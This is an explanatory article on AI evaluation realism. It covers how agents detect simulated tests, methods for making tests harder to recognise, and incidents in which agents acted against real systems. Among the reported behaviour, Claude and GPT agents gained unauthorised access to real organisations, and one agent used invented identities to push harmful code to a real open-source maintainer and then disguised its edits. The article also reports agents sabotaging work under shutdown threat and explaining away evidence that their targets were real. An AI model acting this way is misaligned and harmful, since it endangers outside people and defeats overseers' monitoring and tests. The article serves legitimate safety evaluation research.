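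The win rate depends heavily on the real transcripts chosen for comparison. When Kissane and colleagues paired real transcripts with each other, Sonnet 4.5 consistently ranked conversations with harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary ones, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro did so to a lesser extent. A simulated cyber attack might therefore lose every comparison with a routine programming session, even if the simulation were perfect.

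An evaluator who wants the win rate of a cyber range therefore needs transcripts of agents attacking real networks, and very few exist. Lin and colleagues' runs on a university network are suitable, but runs on a single network would not be enough, because a model could learn to recognise that network instead of learning what real networks have in common. Kissane and colleagues had a similar problem when they hid one test transcript among many real ones. The model seemed to pick out whichever transcript was unusually long, so they went back to comparing transcripts in pairs.

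### Separating suspicious tasks from suspicious environments

An agent may suspect that it is being tested because the task is unusual or because the environment looks fake. Souly and colleagues separated these two causes by running real coding tasks through a simulated environment.

They started with records of AISI staff using Claude Code. A language model summarised each job, and Petri's auditor then simulated the same job for the tested model. For this they built a more realistic set-up than Petri's own, with instructions and tools that imitate Claude Code's. They worked these out by inspecting the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic. This gave them three groups of transcripts:

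| Transcripts | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Staff usage | Real coding jobs | Real |
| Re-created jobs | The same coding jobs | Simulated |
| Sabotage tests | Safety research with opportunities for sabotage | Simulated |

If models can distinguish the re-created jobs from staff usage, the environment contains cues that reveal the test. If they can distinguish only the sabotage tests from staff usage, those cues come from the task instead.

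The three Claude models that Souly and colleagues tested in this way could hardly recognise the re-created jobs. The pre-release version of Opus 4.5 did best, identifying the simulated transcript in 62% of pairs (a 38% win rate for the simulation), while the other two scored below 50%. But all three found the sabotage tests more test-like than staff usage, and they often noted in their reasoning that the situation was sensitive and the stakes were high.

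Writing style may explain part of this result. The real transcripts all came from Sonnet 4.5, while each tested model produced its own simulated ones. Li and colleagues found that transcripts by Opus 4.5 look especially realistic, which may have made its re-created jobs harder to recognise.

It matters whether an agent suspects a test because of the task or because the environment looks fake. Suspicion caused by the task may be harmless. An agent asked to break into a hospital's network in real use might also suspect a test, and as long as it is equally suspicious in both settings, the sandbox still represents the real situation. Suspicion caused by a fake-looking environment would not arise in real use, so it can make the agent act differently in the sandbox.

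A builder can therefore repair the environment but should be careful about repairing the task. Kissane and colleagues show that a better environment helps little when the task is the problem. In one scenario, the tested model received alerts that it would soon be shut down and had the chance to prevent it. The win rate was near zero even with real instructions and tools. Rewriting the scenario to be more detailed and believable raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the real instructions and tools to the rewritten scenario raised it only to 19.3%.

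### Making a simulated test harder to recognise

Petri 2.0 added a filter, a separate model that checks each of the auditor's actions and returns it for rewriting if it looks implausible. In tests reported by Anthropic, the filter alone reduced voiced suspicion by a median of 37.2% across Claude models. Revised scenarios alone reduced it by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%.

Making the environments more realistic also led some models to take fewer unrequested actions. Anthropic thinks they may have missed the opportunities, which now appeared later and among ordinary material. An evaluator could mistake the drop for better behaviour.

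In September 2026, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, introduced two further methods. The first, critique refinement, improves what the auditor does at each turn:

1. The auditor drafts four possible next actions.
2. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use.
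3. The auditor revises the draft, and another copy of the tested model picks the more realistic of the two versions. Each draft goes through this twice.
4. The four surviving versions compete in a knockout, and the auditor uses the winner.

The second method, DISH, runs the tested model inside a real coding agent such as Claude Code. The model then receives the same instructions, tool descriptions and automatic reminders as in real use.

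The table shows realism win rates, with each tested model judging its own transcripts. The coding tests used a separate, smaller set of 24 scenarios, 12 of which were rewordings of the other 12.

| Tested model | General tests: Petri alone | General tests: critique refinement | Coding tests: Petri alone | Coding tests: DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
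| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

On the coding tests, DISH also had a higher win rate than Petri's earlier filter and Kissane and colleagues' library of real material. For GPT-5.5, neither of those got above 1%, while DISH reached 3% and the two new methods together reached 9%. Only the gains from DISH on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant.

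These are large relative gains from a very low start. At a win rate of 9%, GPT-5.5 still identifies the test in 91% of pairs. The gains may also be somewhat inflated, because copies of the same model criticise the drafts, choose between them and then judge the finished transcript. The method could be removing whatever that model rates poorly. Using a different model as the judge would show how far the improvement carries over.

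Extra computing alone was less effective than critique refinement. When Ahlqvist and colleagues gave Petri's auditor 235 turns instead of 30 and selected the most realistic version of each conversation, the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 was 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same scenarios.

Critique refinement can move a run away from its intended scenario, because the most realistic next step is often to drop the test. Ahlqvist and colleagues had two models score how closely each run followed its scenario, on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-5.5, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Only about 9% of GPT-5.5's critiques reflected the specific purpose of the test, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. Win rates still improved in runs that stayed close to the scenario, so drift doesn't explain the whole gain.

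The results also show why evaluators shouldn't rely on counting a model's remarks about being tested. In another version of the method, with 11 rounds of criticism, the score for voiced suspicion in Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 19% to under 1% of the maximum. Yet the win rate rose only from 3% to 11%, so the model could still identify the test in 89% of pairs.

Ahlqvist and colleagues repeated Souly and colleagues' experiment with newer models. They took the first message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions, had the auditor simulate the rest, and paired each simulation with the original session. Neither method alone reached a 20% win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, so those models recognised the simulation in more than 80% of pairs even though the task was ordinary. The earlier near-chance result therefore doesn't apply to these models. The newer models may be better at spotting simulations,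 or comparing two versions of the same job may make the differences easier to see.

### Replaying real usage

An evaluator can start from a record of real work instead of inventing an environment. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe two ways to do this. LURE, a method by Ivanov and Africa (2026), replays a real agent's session and adds the test request at the end, so the tested model reaches the request after a long, genuine history. OpenAI's deployment simulation takes the beginning of a real conversation, with identifying details removed, and has a new model write the next response. In this simulation, the models' evaluation awareness was close to its level in actual use.

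Replay removes many of the cues in the table above, since the names, clutter and history are real. Differences in style can remain, because the earlier turns usually come from an older model that may write differently from the tested one. Li and colleagues checked whether having the tested model rewrite the end of a conversation removed this cue. Even after it had rewritten the last nine messages, the identity of the original writer explained 8% to 11% of the variation in scores. They recommend taking real transcripts from the same family of models where possible.

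Long agent tasks are a further problem for replay, because a record contains results only for the commands that the original agent ran. If the new agent searches a different folder, the result has to come from a working copy of the original system or be invented. Replay is therefore easiest when the evaluator is testing a single decision, such as whether the agent uses a password it has just found. It is much less suited to a 32-step attack in which every run takes a different route.

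Records of dangerous work are also scarce. A security firm could record agents in authorised penetration tests, but the transcripts would contain details of its clients' security weaknesses. Removing those details could leave the same kind of placeholder names that make invented environments recognisable.

### Practitioners and agents in the same environment

There seems to be no published study in which practitioners and agents rated the realism of the same dangerous-capability environment. Needham and colleagues compared people and models on transcripts from many sources. The more recent studies of win rates used models as judges. Ahlqvist and colleagues had people label 65 transcripts, but only to check whether an automatic grader could recognise remarks about being tested.

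Without such a study, an evaluator can't use an expert review to predict how suspicious an agent will be. Six experts might all approve a range that an agent recognises as simulated from its timestamps. Experts might also reject a range for lacking old equipment, while the agent suspects nothing because it hasn't learned that real companies keep any. Nobody knows how common either case is, or whether experts and agents would at least agree on which of two ranges is more realistic.

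A first study would not need many people. An evaluator could pair transcripts of agents in a cyber range with transcripts of agents in authorised tests of real networks, and ask both penetration testers and models to pick the real one. The same model should have produced both transcripts in a pair, so that differences in writing style don't reveal which is real, and the tasks should be equally aggressive.

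Both the practitioners and the models should also list the details that made the environment look like a test. If both groups list the absence of employee logins, the builder should add simulated users. If only the models list file dates, the builder has found a flaw that a human review would have missed. Practitioners could then work in the range and judge it again, which would show whether people notice more when they use an environment than when they read about it.

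## What mistaken beliefs about realism do to test results

Sandbox builders try to make an agent mistake a test for reality, because an agent that believes its surroundings are real should act as it would outside the test. The opposite mistake can do harm, because an agent that wrongly thinks it is in a test may attack a real company it believes is fictional.

| | The agent takes it for a test | The agent takes it for reality |
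|---|---|---|
| It is a test | Correct, but the agent may behave differently in real use | Mistaken, and the result is a better guide to real use |
| It is real | Mistaken, and the agent may cause harm it would otherwise avoid | Correct |

An agent that becomes more suspicious makes the first error less often and the second more often. Anthropic sees this risk in its own models. Many of the environments it trains them in are simulations, so the models may lean towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure.

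### Effects on skill and on choices

An agent's abilities don't necessarily change when it suspects it is being tested. An agent that is certain Zero Energy is a test still has to find a way to the administrator's password hash, and the same commands work regardless of what it believes. Its success rate may therefore still be a fair measure of its skill.

Mistaken beliefs about realism can change what the agent chooses to do. If it assumes that nobody is watching, it may scan noisily, which has no consequences in a cyber range without defenders. It may give up early because it thinks nothing is at stake, or fail on purpose because it expects a high score to lead to restrictions. It may also treat a forbidden shortcut as part of the puzzle.

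Some of these choices affect the skill score. Suppose an agent solves a range by the permitted route in 40 of 100 runs, and in another 20 it reaches the flag by attacking a machine outside the exercise. A program that checks only the flag records 60% success. If the agent had thought the outside machine was real and left it alone, the score would have been 40%, with no change in skill.

Suspecting a test can make a model behave better or worse. Google DeepMind's *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models usually acted more safely when they recognised a test. Sometimes they acted worse, for example because they concluded that the test measured their ability to deceive and that they should pass it.

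### Did realism or the missing nudge reduce the sabotage?

*Gram* (2026) describes an automated tool that Google DeepMind built to measure how often agents sabotage the work they are given. The tool ran Gemini models through 17 simulated scenarios that gave them an incentive to sabotage their work. The models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs, and in up to 8% when the auditing model pushed harder for misbehaviour. Google DeepMind attributes many of these cases to "overeagerness", meaning the model played a role too willingly or pursued its goal too hard.

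More realistic environments tend to bring sabotage close to zero, according to WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Tests AI Controls on One Million Agent Tasks* (2026). The crude environments could have caused the sabotage, but builders who make a scenario more realistic usually also remove nudges, the details that push an agent towards misbehaving.

In one Gram scenario, the agent had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing the agent. A second agent, the investigator, edited the scenario and reran it to find out which details affected the rate of sabotage. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) cut the rate from 6.2% to 0.2%. Removing a description of the agent as "a powerful agentic AI" in a "sandboxed environment" reduced it further.

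The threat gave the agent a motive, so removing it changed more than the realism. The word "sandboxed" is closer to a pure realism cue, but almost no sabotage remained by the time the investigator removed it. In this scenario, the threat seems to have caused most of the sabotage, though removing the sandbox wording first might also have produced a large drop.

Starting from a scenario already known to produce sabotage creates a further problem. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Propensity Inference* that researchers often adjust a scenario until a model misbehaves, after which almost any change is likely to reduce the misbehaviour. An investigator could check for this by also rewriting a few sentences that should not affect the model's behaviour.

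Even if the nudge caused all of the sabotage, the sabotage may still matter. A commenter under *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* argues that a model too sensitive to trigger phrases has an alignment problem, because people won't avoid every such phrase in real use. The commenter is right about the model, but 6.2% is not an estimate of how often real spreadsheets would provoke sabotage.

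Making tests more realistic can raise or lower the amount of misbehaviour they find. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made simulated tests harder to recognise, scores for concerning behaviour fell for GPT-5.5 but rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5's original score came largely from drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when it found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down and couldn't reach a human. The more realistic tests never combined these three conditions, but they contained more harmful requests hidden in routine work. Sonnet 4.6 went along with these hidden requests more often than it had with open ones.

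### Varying one factor at a time

Järviniemi and colleagues, at AISI, designed a study that can separate such causes. They built 11 environments in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting it down. They randomly and independently varied 12 factors, each either on or off or set to one of several values. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

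They fitted a model in which each factor multiplies the odds of such unsanctioned behaviour:

odds = exp(b + c1 + c2 + ... + c12)

Here b sets the starting level, and each c is the effect of one factor at its current value. A factor that multiplies the odds by 1.5 raises a 5% rate to about 7.3% and a 50% rate to 60%.

AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports that giving the agent an explicit goal and putting that goal in conflict with what the humans wanted each raised unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5. When either factor had a clear effect on a single model in a single environment, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Telling the model not to do things that humans would disapprove of also had a large effect.

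The factor closest to realism was the amount of material unrelated to the task, such as other emails in an inbox. Adding such material increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, decreased it in Meta's, made almost no difference in Google's, and had mixed effects in OpenAI's. An evaluator who had tested only one company's models could have concluded that a richer environment makes agents safer or more dangerous, depending on which company it was.

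Extra emails are only a small part of realism, and the environments were artificial in other ways. The first versions typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so Järviniemi and colleagues adjusted them until some appeared. They tested the changes on randomly chosen combinations of factors to avoid favouring one explanation, but they warn that the results may not apply to ordinary use.

Nudges also affect how realistic a scenario seems. A conflict between the agent's goal and the humans' made the Claude 4.5 models more likely to remark that they were in a test, though it at most doubled the odds. Removing the conflict therefore takes away a motive and also makes the scenario more believable. To separate the two effects in Gram's spreadsheet scenario, an evaluator could run crude and realistic versions, each with and without the threat. If sabotage stays at 6% in the realistic version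 with the threat and disappears from the crude version without it, the threat is responsible.

### Three models that reached real organisations

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The evaluators had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* gives the first account of how the models reacted to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were real and carried on, Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself otherwise, and an internal research model recognised that its target was real and stopped.

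In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that corrected parts of this account. It said it should not have used the models' statements to make such strong claims about what they believed. It had also found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

For this assessment, Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to new copies of two of the models, without the rest of the transcript. It also edited the transcripts and let the models continue from there.

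| Model | Its stated view | Evidence it called real at the time | Evidence a new copy called real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Not measured this way | Not measured this way |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | 1% | 79% |
| Internal research model | A copy of the whole internet, until it recognised a company | 31% | 66% |

The two percentages for Mythos 5 cover the whole run, while those for the research model cover only the time it spent testing whether the internet was real. The research model would probably look less careful if Anthropic had counted its whole run.

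Opus 4.7 correctly believed that the company was real but wrongly believed that it had permission to access the system, so a more realistic environment would not have corrected its mistake. When Anthropic interrupted the run with questions, the model said in 89% of its answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had authority to access the system. Adding a record of a long-established business to the transcript hardly changed its behaviour, and it acted against the company in about two thirds of replays either way. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and in almost all of those replays the model only read data. A direct note from the operator stopped the behaviour completely.

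Mythos 5 mistook a real situation for a test and explained away most signs that it was real. Shortly after it settled on its most harmful plan, it acknowledged a possible effect on the real world in up to 88% of answers. Later in the run, that share fell to almost zero, though the evidence had not become weaker.

The research model tried harder to find out whether its environment was real. It ran tests and found evidence on both sides, including real security certificates and replies that seemed too fast for the real internet. It eventually decided to stop, which looked reassuring in July, but when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. When Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one, the model never stopped.

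The research model may have persisted in its mistake because its assigned target had shut down, leaving it unable to finish the task or end it without penalty. Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty, then replayed the incident from the moment the target disappeared. The model ended the task in every replay. The model in the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command didn't work.

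### AISI's incident in July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions that AI agents took on the live internet between 25 and 28 July 2026, while AISI was comparing two cyber ranges. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

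The totals imply that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so being online was not a sign that something had gone wrong. AISI had not told them to leave outside people and systems alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the agent think it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. AISI found that the faulty prompt doesn't explain every case, since some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

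It is less clear what the agents believed. In August, AISI described its evidence as a "mixed picture" and could not say when an agent understood that it was acting in the real world. According to the technical report, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

The agents' behaviour doesn't settle whether they thought the situation was real. When somebody publicly questioned the harmful code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. We would expect this from an agent that thought a real person might stop it, but an agent that thought it was in an elaborate game, with a simulated maintainer to persuade, might have done the same.

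AISI published a follow-up in October 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why Mythos 5 attempted the attack and what this means for oversight. The title treats the behaviour as a fault in the model. It can be a fault even if it came from a mistaken belief, because a careful agent that was unsure whether a maintainer was real would have left them alone.

### What a rate measured in simulation shows

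In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that the target will later install) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

How far such a rate applies to real work depends on what the agent thought was happening. Let q be the share of runs in which the agent treats its surroundings as fake, f the rate of harmful actions in those runs, and w the rate in the other runs. Then

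measured rate = q × f + (1 - q) × w

One model can have a higher measured attack rate than another solely because it recognises simulations more often. Suppose that Astra and Sol both attack in half of the runs they treat as fake and never in the others. If Astra treats 58.4% of runs as fake and Sol 12.6%, the formula gives exactly 29.2% and 6.3%. Neither model would attack in real work that it recognised as real. These values of q and f are invented, but they are consistent with the published rates.

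This is a practical concern. Anthropic recreated the July incidents in simulation and ran the scenario 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model had written, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. Taken at face value, those statements imply that w is zero for all three models and that Mythos 5 treated at least 82% of the runs as fake.

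Suppose that Opus 5 treated 62% of the runs as fake and acted harmfully in half of those, which would account for its 31% rate of harmful action. In ordinary work, it might mistake reality for a test 2% of the time, and the harmful rate would then be 1%. In a real situation as confusing as the July incidents, the rate could be 31% again. Anthropic doesn't know how often such situations arise, and it notes that the simulated rates are probably too high because the auditing model was trying to provoke misbehaviour.

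A simulated rate is still useful because it shows that the agent is willing to do harm when it thinks nothing is real, and the July incidents show that an agent can be wrong about that. The real runs give only a rough check on the size of the rate. One harmful run in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 15%, and the real tasks differed from the simulated ones. Evaluators should report the harmful rate separately for runs that the agent treated as fake and as real, if they can tell them apart.

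### Whether a model's statements reveal its beliefs

The best case for believing a model's statements comes from Opus 4.7, which said that the company was real and that it had permission. If it believed this, new evidence that the company was real should not change its behavior, but new evidence about permission should. Both predictions were correct. The research model's statements also affected its behavior. It stopped in every replay when Anthropic inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the environment was real, and in none when the sentence said that the environment was simulated.

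Mythos 5 is the best evidence against the view that a model will stop acting harmfully once it sees signs that the target is real. Anthropic replayed the test and added evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed to its harmful plan. The share of replays in which the model said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit message that the system was on the public internet made it drop its original route, and in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

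Its answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% of answers that Anthropic described as private notes. When it admitted to some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time.

Tools that inspect a model's internals provide weaker evidence. In 19% of the 234 actions that Mythos 5 explicitly described as simulated, one tool found a sign that the model had registered the environment as real. Anthropic treats this result only as a hint because the tool's output can include fabrications.

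These results don't show that Mythos 5 was lying. A model can reason its way to a convenient conclusion and then rely on it, as people do, and Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew it was being misleading. But the statements can't serve as an excuse without further checks, and they can also mislead a reviewer. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the monitor could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't.

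An evaluator can test what an agent says about realism. If an agent says it is acting only because the target is simulated, it should stop when it sees evidence that the target is real. The direct test is to edit the transcript and rerun the agent, though the edits can look artificial, and the agent may continue simply because it has already started. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when placed immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when placed three steps earlier.

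### Practitioners know that they are being tested

Practitioners in a sandbox don't show how they would act under real risk either. They know it is a test and that they have permission to attack everything in it. A mistake won't put them in prison or shut down a hospital. Even the professionals Lin and colleagues observed on a live network had the university's consent.

Practitioners' sandbox runs are good evidence of skill and speed but weak evidence about caution. Suppose practitioners take 20 hours in a sandbox and would take 30 on a comparable real network, because they would work slowly to avoid detection. The ratio of real to sandbox time, r(human), is then 1.5, so an agent that takes 10 hours in the sandbox should take 15 on the real network. If the agent mistakes the real network for another test, it won't slow down, and it will finish in 10 hours or get caught.

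Evaluators can't remove this limit by deceiving practitioners, since they can't hire people to commit what those people believe is a crime. They can penalize carelessness, for instance by ending a run and withholding a bonus when a monitor detects the practitioner. This would encourage caution in people, but losing a bonus is much milder than prosecution and has no obvious equivalent for an agent.

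Mistakes about the limits of an exercise are easier to compare between practitioners and models. An evaluator could tell practitioners that a range is sealed, then let them come across a simulated system that appears to belong to an unrelated company. Many would presumably stop and ask the organiser. The agents in Anthropic's incidents had nobody to ask, so a fair comparison would let both groups ask questions or end the task. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so an evaluator could show practitioners the evidence in the order the model received it. If they also called most of it simulated, that would suggest the exercise would have misled anyone, but if they recognised the real internet early, it would suggest the model was more clearly at fault.
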